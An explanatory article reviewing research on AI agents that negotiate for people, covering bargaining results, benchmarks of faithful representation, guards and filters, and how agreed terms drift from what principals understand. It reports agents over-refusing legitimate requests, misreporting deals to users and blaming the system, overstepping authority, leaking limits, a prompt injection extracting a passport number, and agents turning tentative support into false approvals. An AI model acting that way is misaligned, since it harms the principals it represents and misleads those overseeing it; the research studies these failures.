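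As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, compared with about twice for the other models, and then came down faster than any of them. This only works if an eager buyer doesn't wait for the price to fall. o3 kept 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% against another copy of o3. Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, giving up about two-thirds of the remaining distance to its limit in each round, yet it closed the smallest share of deals, 86.4%. The tournament included only five models, which differ in many ways, so it can't prove that these habits caused the results. It does show that a model can bargain hard and still reach a deal almost every time, since o3 closed 98% of its deals as a buyer.

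In the other 200 listings, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no deal made sense. When o3 was buying, GPT-4.1 still sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. In the coffee example, this would be like a roaster that needs $19 per kg selling at $17 to a café that would pay at most $18. The café, as the better bargainer, gains $1 per kg, but the roaster loses $2, so together they are $1 worse off.

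### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small open models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, to negotiate better. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiated against GPT-4.1 eight times from the same starting point, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that scored above average.

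Imitation made the models more demanding. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. The larger model became so demanding as a seller that its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell to 20.4%, and the larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99%. The larger model's share as a seller was then 40.2%, almost exactly what it had been before imitation.

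After imitation training, the smaller model rarely sold at a loss when no worthwhile deal existed. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 4% of such cases against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini, a model it had not trained with. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. A profitable deal earned the model points in proportion to its share of the surplus, but selling at a loss and walking away both earned zero points for the outcome, so the scoring did not favor walking away.

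After reinforcement learning, the larger model closed more deals again and averaged 40% of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. After imitation training, it had averaged at most about 34%, because it reached a deal in only half its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and the imitation-trained sellers kept no more than 68% of the surplus in any price range. The 40% is barely above the 38% it averaged before any training. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for deals made at a loss, but they have not yet tested it.

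### Value created, transferred and destroyed

In the supplier-and-buyer simulation in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents agree on a quantity and a total payment, so their terms can change the size of the surplus as well as how it is divided. The supplier makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60, but the number of customers is uncertain. Only the buyer knows whether to expect about 80 customers or about 40.

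If the buyer expects demand of 80 units, give or take 10, the best order is 80 units. The expected surplus is then about $2,160, though some units may go unsold. An order of 60 units would create only about $1,795. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, which the payment then divides between the two sides. At 80 units, a payment of about $3,480 would split the surplus evenly, and each additional $100 would go from the buyer's share to the supplier's.

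The researchers compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly as it sees the other side's moves. The equilibrium gives a benchmark for the quantity, the split and the time to reach a deal. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations, varying the models, the prompts and how patient each side was. The main results come from 2,160 of these, in which each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

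The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. The strongest group of models achieved 98.9% of that surplus, and the weakest 91%. Most of the shortfall came from poorly chosen quantities. Suppliers that made the first offer suggested 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the 40 and 80 that the buyer might need. In equilibrium, they would have designed that offer to reveal which kind of buyer they faced.

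The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Each agent's prompt included a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, which reduced its gain with every round. After discounting, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. But a round between two models takes seconds, and hardly any business loses 10% of a deal's value in that time, let alone 60%. The paper treats the 66.2% figure as a stress test.

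The study also counts loss-making contracts as destroyed value. The weakest models agreed to terms on which one side expected to lose money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini alone did so in 36.2%. But these contracts do not necessarily reduce the combined total. A buyer who pays $4,700 for 80 units expects to lose about $140, while the supplier gains $2,300, so the total is still $2,160. The deal looks efficient from outside even though the buyer's principal has lost money, so a high total does not prove that an agent is safe to use.

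The split depended heavily on the provider. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, and reached 91% for Qwen3-Max. That could be because Qwen3-Max is a strong buyer or because it is a weak supplier. To find out which, the researchers also paired it with the top models from the other companies, and as a supplier it kept only 27.3% of the surplus. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself but took more than GPT-5.2 as both buyer and supplier. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when buying from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when the two swapped roles.

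Patience also affected the split, in the direction that Rubinstein's theory predicts but by less. When the buyer was impatient and the supplier patient, the buyer got 40%, compared with about 13% in the theory's equilibrium. The paper's calculation included four factors, but not the provider, and together they explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. The paper attributes 90% of that explained variation to patience, which is about 14% of the total.

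### When agents know each other's limits

Giving agents more information might enlarge the total, since two agents that know each other's values can find the best deal at once. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They kept the goods and rules the same and changed only what the prompts revealed about the other side. Most of the negotiations paired a model with a copy of itself, so the results are better evidence about the total than about which model would win.

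In one game, two agents bartered units of two resources. With "coarse" information, each agent knew which resource the other valued more, and with "full" information it knew the exact values. Full information reduced the total gain for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. Erdogan and colleagues traced the losses partly to counter-offers that increased the proposer's gain while reducing the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for this, GPT-6 Sol made 1.5 such counter-offers per negotiation with full information, up from 0.63. As a share of the maximum total, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 points and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

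In a game about the price of a single good, the total surplus was fixed, but the split could be extreme. When the game allowed only one offer and one answer, GPT-5.1 with full information took 97.3% of the surplus as a seller making the offer and 0.4% as a seller answering one. This is close to what theory predicts for a take-it-or-leave-it offer and far from what people usually do. Longer conversations made the split more even for most models, but with six messages Grok 4.7 still took 98.7% as a seller going first and 17.4% as a seller going second.

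The largest losses came in *double auctions*, in which several buyers and sellers submit prices at the same time. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, who could each trade one unit. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Pairs traded in that order, each at the midpoint of its two prices, until a pair's bid was lower than its asking price. With coarse information, agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

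| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents were matched with the right partners. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs that the software formed could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. They lost gains because each side could see the other's limit and priced with that in mind. With full information, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. A roaster that knows the café could pay $18 may ask for $17.50, while the café, knowing the roaster could accept $14, may bid $14.50. Both would have been happy with $16, but the auction has no second round in which they could agree on it. Trades that offered large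 gains were affected most, because a wide gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value leaves more room for both sides to overreach.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which shows that worthwhile deals can fail because information is private. The theorem does not imply that deals will succeed once everyone knows everything. With full information, the agents still have to settle on one of the many prices that would suit both, and here they had to do it without talking.

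Full information was more useful when a good deal was hard to find. With ten resources to barter instead of two, full information increased the total for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, which proposed the deal with the largest total. Both agents had to accept it, and the results were close to the maximum. A platform that hosts two agents might therefore get better results by keeping their limits confidential and using them to suggest terms than by showing them to both sides.

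Pairing different models did not solve the auction problem. Full information reduced the gains by 4.9 to 14.6 points in all six combinations tested. The researchers supplied the other side's true values. A real agent would have to guess those values or get its counterpart to reveal them, and might get them wrong.

### A larger share or a larger total?

A better model can help its user by winning a larger share of a deal's value or by increasing the total value. The price effects in Project Deal concern only how the value is divided. Compared with Haiku, Opus raised the average price by $2.68 as a seller and lowered it by $2.45 as a buyer. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, these estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents, so each side would be paying for the better model mainly to avoid being the only one without it.

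A better model can still be worth the cost to both sides if it increases the total surplus. In the supply-chain simulation, the strongest models created almost eight percentage points more of the possible surplus than the weakest. The strongest were so close to the maximum that further improvement could do little except move money from one principal to the other. Strong models can also leave a lot of value unclaimed, as Opus 5.5 did in the auctions.

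The total is much harder to measure outside a simulation, because nobody assigns each item a known value. In Project Deal, Opus completed more deals, but a deal creates value only if the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Whatever the price, the second snowboard was probably worth less to him than to almost any other snowboarder in the office.

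## How faithfully does an agent represent its principal?

The agent that bought its principal a second, identical snowboard failed him, even if it got an excellent price. Price and surplus measure how well an agent bargains, but not whether it bargained for the right thing or followed its instructions.

An agent can fail its principal in three ways. It may not know what the principal wants. It may know but give way when the other side pushes. Or it may do something the principal has not allowed, such as accepting terms that needed approval or revealing the principal's limit. These failures need different remedies. A longer interview with the principal could help an agent that doesn't know the principal's preferences, but it wouldn't stop an agent from revealing a limit it already knows.

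### What an agent learns in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much agents knew about the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Each then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to swap the book for a better one. The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with the ones their agents made.

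Anthropic checked all 45 possible pairs of the ten books to see whether the agent preferred the same book as its principal, and the two agreed on 61% of them. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the chat added about five pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. We shouldn't expect any agent to reach 100%, since people might rank the same books differently a week later. Still, an agent that misjudges almost four in ten pairs will often get its principal the wrong book.

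The agents traded well with the information they had. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their principals.

Anthropic also tested how much the agents' instructions mattered by telling half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports that 201 employees took part. Ruthlessness improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved it by six times as much, about 0.12. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books that their principals had ranked lower so that nobody would go without. Those agents followed Anthropic's instructions at their principals'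 expense.

Colliander adds that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with human brokers and advisers, who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The ranking exercise could serve as that test. A service could ask new users to rank a few options, compare their rankings with the agent's guesses, and continue the interview if the two differ too much.

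### Does it matter who writes the instructions?

Both of Anthropic's markets suggest that telling an agent to bargain hard makes little difference, and in *Project Deal* it had no detectable effect on prices. But *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that the results depend heavily on who writes the instructions.

Participants in that study wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them in an experimental marketplace. The researchers compared the results with those of people negotiating directly in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people. The researchers paired agents with different counterparts, which let them separate the effect of an agent's author from the effect of its opponent. Who wrote an agent's instructions affected outcomes as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more.

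The gender and personality of the person who wrote an agent's instructions helped predict how well the agent did, even though the agent had no information about either. Some of these patterns were reversed in negotiations between people, so the agents weren't simply copying how their authors would have bargained. Imas and colleagues also found large differences in what they call "machine fluency", the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue what its author wants.

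Agents can get different outcomes and still all be faithful. A seller who asks for a quick sale will probably get less money, but her agent will have done what she wanted. With poor machine fluency, by contrast, the agent pursues something its principal didn't intend.

The findings can be reconciled because Anthropic compared the average results of two styles, while Imas and colleagues measured differences between individual authors. Suppose half of all authors write clear instructions and gain $3, while the other half write muddled ones and lose $3. If ruthless and friendly authors are equally likely to write muddled instructions, the two styles will have the same average result, even though authors with clear instructions do $6 better than those with muddled ones.

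Participants also had different amounts of control over their agents' instructions. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed everyone, and Anthropic used their answers to create a system prompt for each agent, so someone who explained things badly could still end up with a competent prompt. In the book market, Anthropic chose the two styles itself. The participants in Imas and colleagues' study wrote their own instructions, which gave them many more ways to help or harm their agents. Entrants in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition also wrote their own prompts, and Colliander reports that warm agents consistently did better there than cold and ruthless ones.

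Differences in the participants and the goods they traded may explain some of the difference in results. Anthropic's employees probably know how to instruct Claude, so machine fluency may have varied less among them than among the general public. People also have little to gain from hard bargaining when the average item costs $20, and perhaps even less when they are swapping one book for another. But none of these experiments changed only the population or only the task.

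Instructions mattered in both experiments where people wrote their own, and hardly at all in the two where Anthropic controlled how the instructions reached the agent. Freedom to write instructions seems the best explanation for this difference, but the four experiments differed in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, a café owner who isn't used to instructing models would do better with a good interview than with an empty text box.

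### Concessions, leaks and refusals

Some agents act against their principals' interests even when those interests are clear. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a shop's AI agent to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Human counterparties may be more inventive than another agent would be.

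Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, attribute this weakness to training. Developers train models to please the person they are talking to. That works when this person is the user, but a negotiating agent also talks to someone who wants a worse deal for its principal. Li and Shi built a test called PrincipalBench, in which the agent receives a briefing from its principal and has a separate conversation with a counterparty, played by another language model. Its 75 exercises cover six kinds of failure. Suppose the agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and the owner's secret minimum is $12,000:

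- *Leakage* means revealing a secret directly, for example by telling the buyer that the owner would take $12,000.
- *Capitulation* means giving up the principal's position under pressure, for example by accepting $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave.
- *Posture* means weakening the principal's position without stating a secret, for example by remarking that the owner seems keen to sell.
- *Authoring* means putting the secret or the concession into a document, such as a listing that invites offers of $12,000.
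- *Moderation* concerns other people's secrets, for example when an agent acting for a witness names the other witnesses.
- *Over-refusal* means turning down a legitimate request, for example when the owner asks for a summary of her own notes and the agent treats them as confidential.

A program searches each conversation for several wordings of each secret. Two language models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, also judge whether the agent harmed its principal and how. Another check discards runs in which the agent sent no messages, because a crashed agent would otherwise be scored as having leaked nothing.

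Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the exercises, each with three different prompts, and repeated the tests five times. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases on average, including DeepSeek-V3.1 (12.3%), Claude Opus (18.1%) and Claude Sonnet (19.5%). GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%.

The three models with the highest failure rates leaked the least. The table compares them with the models that failed least often, on the original exercises and on 24 new ones.

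| Models and exercises | Refused a legitimate request | Revealed a secret | Revealed the principal's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low failure rate, original | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Low failure rate, new | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| High failure rate, original | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| High failure rate, new | 82% | 1% | 0% |

Ranking these models by leakage alone is misleading, because the group with GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B would come out best even though it kept secrets mainly by refusing to do much of the job. An agent that answers every message with "I can't discuss that" would keep the café's $18 secret but fail to buy any coffee.

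The original exercises heavily penalized models that refuse too much, because they included many requests that a faithful agent should grant. But Li and Shi wrote the new exercises to cover all six kinds of failure about equally, and the three models still failed in at least 76% of cases. Only about a sixth of the new exercises were designed to catch over-refusal, so the models must also have refused legitimate requests in other situations.

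The scores may also reflect the software around a model. Li and Shi left out GPT-5-nano because its results differed by more than 70 points between the two services they used to reach it.

### Deals outside the mandate

An agent can also go beyond what its principal has authorised. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which adapts duties that US law imposes on human agents. Its agents negotiate over matters such as refunds, medical bills, rent and used goods. Each mandate includes a range of terms that the agent may accept on its own, a range for which it must ask first, and a limit that it must never cross.

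Suppose the café's agent may accept any price up to $16, must ask the owner about prices above $16 and up to $18, and must refuse anything higher. The table applies Liu's main definitions to this mandate.

| Measure | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty breach | A deal worse than the principal's current limit | The agent agrees to $18.50 |
| Authority breach | Accepting terms or sending a protected document without the required approval | The agent agrees to $17 without asking |
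| Stale-mandate breach | A deal within an old limit but outside the new one | The owner lowers the limit to $17, and the agent agrees to $17.50 |
| Limit disclosure | Telling the other side what the limit is | The agent writes that the café can't go above $18 |
| Misreport to the principal | Asking the principal to approve an amount that the other side hasn't offered | The roaster offers $17, and the agent asks the owner to approve $16.50 |

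Liu also counts the disclosure of sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, and of weaknesses, such as an approaching deadline. An agent achieves *faithful success* if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, so the right outcome is to walk away.

Misreports don't count against faithful success because the test can't distinguish a false report from an honest question. An agent that asks the owner to approve $16.50 might be misstating the roaster's offer or asking permission to propose that price. Such requests appeared in 27% of conversations with gpt-oss-20b and in at most 7% with any other model. But gpt-oss-20b also had unusual trouble producing messages in the required format, so its 27% is weak evidence of dishonesty.

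In Liu's test, a fixed program plays the counterparty. If an agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and doesn't improve the offer. A roaster following this rule would ask the café for $18, the café's limit, leaving the café no surplus. A simple rule-based agent achieved faithful success in 92% of scenarios and captured, on average, 70% of the gain available beyond its limit. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the gain fell to zero.

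That is a worst case, since Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Liu also wrote the rules for the rule-based agent knowing how the scenarios were built, which gave the agent an advantage. Its 92% still shows that nearly all the scenarios have a faithful solution.

Seventeen language models, each tested on 1,435 scenarios, did much worse. The table gives results for six of them.

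| Model | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Breached loyalty | Breached authority | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 75% | 82% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50% | 74% | 5% | 4% | 33% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40% | 70% | 1% | 2% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 3% | 13% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 7% | 35% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 6% | 44% | 3% | 20% | 80% |

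The smallest Qwen model revealed its principal's limit as rarely as the best model did, but about three-quarters of its deals were worse than that limit. Granite rarely broke a limit or acted without approval, but it revealed the limit in almost half of its negotiations. Someone who compared models on only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong one.

A completed deal is also weak evidence that an agent represented its principal well. Across all 17 models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach. The rate was 18% for Gemma 4 26B and 96% for the smallest Qwen model.

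In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements that models reached after that, 15% were worse than the new limit, including 13% that would still have met the old one. So in most of these breaches, the agent kept to a limit its principal had already replaced.

Liu also varied the counterparty's tactics. False urgency and invented rules had almost no effect on the average number of breaches. Instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages (*prompt injection*) increased the share of conversations with a breach by 16 percentage points. For example, one message claimed that a compliance check required the customer's passport number, and the agent supplied it.

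Qwen3.5-27B was tested on both benchmarks, with very different results. In Li and Shi's test, it was in a group of three models that refused too much and together revealed secrets in 3% of the original cases, so its own rate was at most about 9%. In Liu's test, it reached a deal in 74% of scenarios and revealed its principal's limit in 33%. The tests used different prompts and tasks, and Liu turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. A model's score on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it would keep a secret elsewhere.

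Liu tested only openly available models with at most 120 billion parameters, and Li and Shi's strongest models are now well behind the frontier. Neither set of failure rates applies directly to the best models of late 2026.

### Instructions, guards and filters

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be more careful. Li and Shi studied more than 50 failures by Claude Sonnet and used them to write a prompt with seven rules. The prompt tells the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger, never to let public offers reach the private limit, and to refuse without listing what it is hiding. In one round of tests, the prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it had no clear effect across the nine more successful models. The models that already refused too much got worse, and GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76%.

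Liu tried the same rules with Qwen3.5-9B. The agent committed fewer breaches, but it reached deals in 26% of scenarios, down from 59% without the rules, and faithful success fell by seven points. Some of the over-refusal may come from confusion about who is speaking. In Li and Shi's tests, the rules led agents to refuse their own principals' requests in 9 of 12 cases designed to provoke this. Labelling each message as coming from the principal or a third party reduced the refusals to 3.

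Li and Shi also trained smaller models to behave like larger ones that had received the rules. This reduced some failures but increased others, and the researchers conclude that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is a structural limit. They also cite Anthropic's finding with larger models that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating.

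These results show that the trade-off between discretion and cooperation is hard to avoid, but a few failed attempts with eight-billion-parameter models don't prove that avoiding it is impossible. Liu's rule-based agent revealed nothing and still succeeded in 92% of scenarios, so the two are compatible at least when the mandate is clear. That agent had only a short list of actions to choose from, and an agent in an open conversation may face a harder choice.

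Ordinary software can enforce some rules without relying on the model. It can check every acceptance against the mandate and block a coffee price above $18, whatever the agent writes. This check would also have stopped the weak buyers in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' price experiment from exceeding their budgets. If the software always uses the owner's latest limit, it can also prevent breaches caused by a stale mandate.

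In Liu's test on Qwen3.5-9B, a guard of this kind removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. Faithful success did not rise significantly, because the guard didn't inspect messages and the agent kept revealing secrets. A guard also needs terms that a program can check, so it can compare $18.50 with $18 but can't check whether "prompt delivery" meets the owner's expectations.

Approval thresholds leave such decisions to the principal. In the coffee example, a threshold of $16 would have sent the proposed price of $16.50 to the owner, while a threshold of $17 would have let the agent accept it alone. A low threshold gives the owner more control but causes more interruptions, so the agent saves less time. Asking has little downside in Liu's test because the simulated principal always answers correctly and at once. A real café owner may be busy serving customers, and may start approving requests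 without reading them if there are too many.

Approval also depends on what the principal sees. If the agent misstates the roaster's offer, the owner may approve terms the roaster never offered. Software can reduce this risk by attaching the roaster's exact offer to each approval request, although later errors in a summary or record can still mislead the owner.

Colliander, citing the Financial Times, writes that Anthropic is considering how often agents should check in with their principals. It has also explored asking users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Signing it might encourage the café owner to think about delivery and set a clear threshold, but the agent could still ignore the document unless other software enforced it.

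Protecting secrets requires filtering what the agent sends. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data firewall that lets through only the user information the task requires. A delivery company might need the café's address but not its sales figures.

A negotiating limit is harder to filter than an address. If software blocks every message containing "$18", the agent can't offer $18 even when that is the only way to get a deal. Liu's detector therefore counts the number only when the agent describes it as a limit. But an agent could still reveal the limit undetected by writing that the café must stay a dollar below $19.

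Offers can also reveal a limit that no message mentions. Suppose the café's agent bids $15, then $16.50, then $17.25. The second increase is half the first, and if the pattern continues, the bids will approach $18. The roaster's agent can work out the limit from these bids. A filter that reads each message separately won't catch this, so the café's agent would also need to concede less predictably.

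A strict filter could also block information that would help the principal. In Liu's test, showing a customer's receipt can persuade a refund desk to offer more, so an agent that withholds it may miss a better deal. The filter has to separate the facts that help from those that hurt, and which facts help depends on the negotiation.

### How much to delegate

A principal who doesn't trust an agent to follow the mandate can ask it for advice and make the decisions personally. The principal can then stop bad offers, but may also stop good ones.

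In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people preferred the Advisor, which suggested moves, to the Delegate, which made moves for them, but average gains were highest with the Delegate. Groups achieved 62.1% of the possible surplus with the Delegate, 56.3% with the Coach and 54.3% with the Advisor. Groups without AI in an earlier study achieved 53.7%.

The Delegate's advantage over playing without AI is not statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), though it would be without the correction (*p* = 0.03). Zhu and colleagues also report that individual players gained most with the Delegate, but this is the group result divided by the three players in each group, so it isn't separate evidence. The experiment suggests that delegation helps but doesn't establish it.

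Players used the Advisor for about 55% of their offers, and when they did, they sent its suggestion unchanged 70.6% of the time. Players who asked the Coach for help kept their original offer 69.5% of the time. The Delegate's offers, which tended to be larger and less even than people's, were sent unchanged because players couldn't veto them.

An agent can increase the total value of trades without representing its principal better. Players who never used the Delegate to make an offer gained 21.8% of the possible surplus on average, while those who used it at least once gained 20.1%. The Delegate's trades were especially generous to the players who accepted them. The difference is small, and it may reflect who the players were, since they chose whether to use the Delegate. Still, a principal who pays for an agent would want to know whether the other side benefits more.

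Preferring the Advisor may have been reasonable given what participants knew. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them that the model played better than people, and each person had only nine turns to judge it. Many said they valued control, and 21% would have preferred no AI help. The researchers suggest a compromise in which the agent acts by default but gives its principal a short time to veto each move.

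Letting principals veto deals would probably help more in the book market than in the chip game. In the chip game, each player's chips had exact values that the model could use, so it didn't have to guess what its principal wanted. Agents in the book market had to infer their principals' preferences from a short chat, and they got them wrong in 39% of pairs. A principal who has already read the book their agent is about to accept can quickly correct that mistake.

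## How do agreed terms drift from what the principals understand?

*Term drift is* the growing difference between the terms two agents settle on and what a principal believes the deal to be. For example, a café owner can approve the words "prompt delivery" and still be wrong about what the coffee roaster has promised.

In term drift, the agents choose words that neither principal would read as the agents do. This can happen even when both agents follow every instruction they receive, so it differs from disobedience, such as agreeing to $18.50 per kg. It also differs from a bad price. At $16.50 per kg, the café may be paying too much, but the owner knows what the price is.

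### From "the next morning" to "prompt"

Suppose the café owner does mention delivery in the interview, and the roaster's van goes out once a week. The phrase might then change as follows.

| Step | Wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | "Prompt, please. The next morning, like now." | Nothing yet |
| Instructions | "Requires prompt delivery" | "The next morning" disappears |
| Dialogue | "Prompt delivery on our usual run is no problem" | The roaster's agent adds a hint about its schedule |
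| Draft | "The supplier will deliver promptly" | The hint disappears |
| Summary | "$16.50 per kg, prompt delivery" | The owner reads "prompt" as the next morning, and the roaster as within a week |
| Approval | "Approved by both parties" | The record now shows an agreement about delivery times that the principals never reached |

The first loss may matter most, because an agent can't follow a condition that never reaches its instructions. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested this with a single agent and no negotiation. The agent emailed clients for a simulated Hong Kong asset manager, while a manager sent six messages pressing it to reach more people. The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions listed the three conditions recipients had to meet, and in 13 of 15 when they said only that it helped with client communications and reporting.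 The firm had the same legal obligations in both cases.

Drafts can also omit things that nobody has mentioned. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models negotiating contracts fail to include contingencies that ordinary language would let them express. If the coffee contract doesn't mention public holidays or a broken-down van, each principal can assume whatever seems natural to them.

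The summary is less of a problem if both principals receive the same words, but each agent may explain the deal to its own principal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can resolve the same ambiguous term differently for different users, who then assume they share a meaning. One agent might explain "prompt" as "fast enough that you won't run out", and the other as "on your normal schedule". Both principals would then feel better informed, even though their understandings of the deal would differ more than before.

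A principal's approval often won't reveal that the agreed terms differ from what the principal understands. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work on contract law, cites research by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson on false consensus bias, the tendency of people reading a contract to overestimate how many others share their reading.

The agent can also misdescribe the deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) gives an example in which two agents divide some items for two simulated users. One agent told its user to expect two hats and a ball, although the other side had proposed to keep the ball. The user approved. The agent's reasoning shows that it then recognised its mistake, but it told the user the system was responsible.

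### How small losses add up

Suppose a qualification such as "the next morning" has a 95% chance of surviving each of the five handoffs in the table, independently of the other handoffs. Its chance of surviving all five is then 0.95⁵, or 77%. A contract with six such qualifications would have only a 21% chance of retaining them all. For a single qualification to have a 95% chance of surviving all five handoffs, it would need a 99% chance at each one.

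This calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent, which they probably aren't, because some qualifications are more fragile than others. Suppose nine in ten always survive, perhaps because they are numbers or dates, and the tenth has an even chance of surviving each handoff. On average, 95% still survive the first handoff, and 90% survive all five, rather than 77%. But a fragile qualification has only a 3% chance of surviving all five. Using the same model at every step could have this effect, because a kind of phrase that the model tends to drop is at risk at every handoff.

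Later steps can also correct earlier ones if they have the original information. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) studied agents that pass opinions about a case along a chain. When an agent received an opinion that differed from the one it would have formed from the evidence alone, it changed that opinion 42% of the time. On average, it moved 24% of the way towards its own judgment. The amount of correction depended partly on which models sent and received the opinion, so there was no fixed rate of loss per handoff.

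The café's drafting software can't make such a correction if it sees only the agents' messages. Giving every step access to the owner's original answers would help, but the café would have to keep any confidential parts from the roaster's side.

### An approval that nobody gave

The most detailed evidence about handoffs comes from a simulated company. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had agents handle a customer's request for an 18% discount. In a meeting, a finance manager said they were personally inclined to support it. The committee that must approve the discount wasn't at the meeting and didn't know about the request.

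Only the first agent sees the transcript. It writes a summary, which other agents use to update the customer database, revise the sales forecast and draft an email. A sales agent decides whether to send the email. The process then runs a second time. Ma and colleagues ran the workflow 150 times, using ten models and five versions of it.

Of the 146 first summaries that could be assessed, 137 left out the wording that marked the manager's support as tentative and personal, but only three misstated whether anyone had made a decision. The false approval usually began at the next step, when an agent had to fill in the database. In 41 runs, the status of the decision first went wrong at that step. The status field had four options, none of which meant that one manager liked the idea and nobody had asked the committee. The notes field held only 200 characters.

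Ma and colleagues traced one false approval. The first summary left out the hedge, and the database then showed the request as under review, although nobody had submitted it. The next two documents still mentioned that the discount needed approval, but an agent then combined the versions and described the discount as approved. The agent that sent this claim to the customer had earlier recognised that the approval was missing.

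That last step is part of a pattern. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the database and the summary when they disagreed. It chose the version that sounded more committed in 41 runs and the more cautious one in nine, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

Errors appeared at a handoff in 96 runs. In 60 of those, later agents caught them before they reached the customer, most often when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. But in 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received a false statement about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The agents sent only about 100 emails, so nearly four in ten were wrong.

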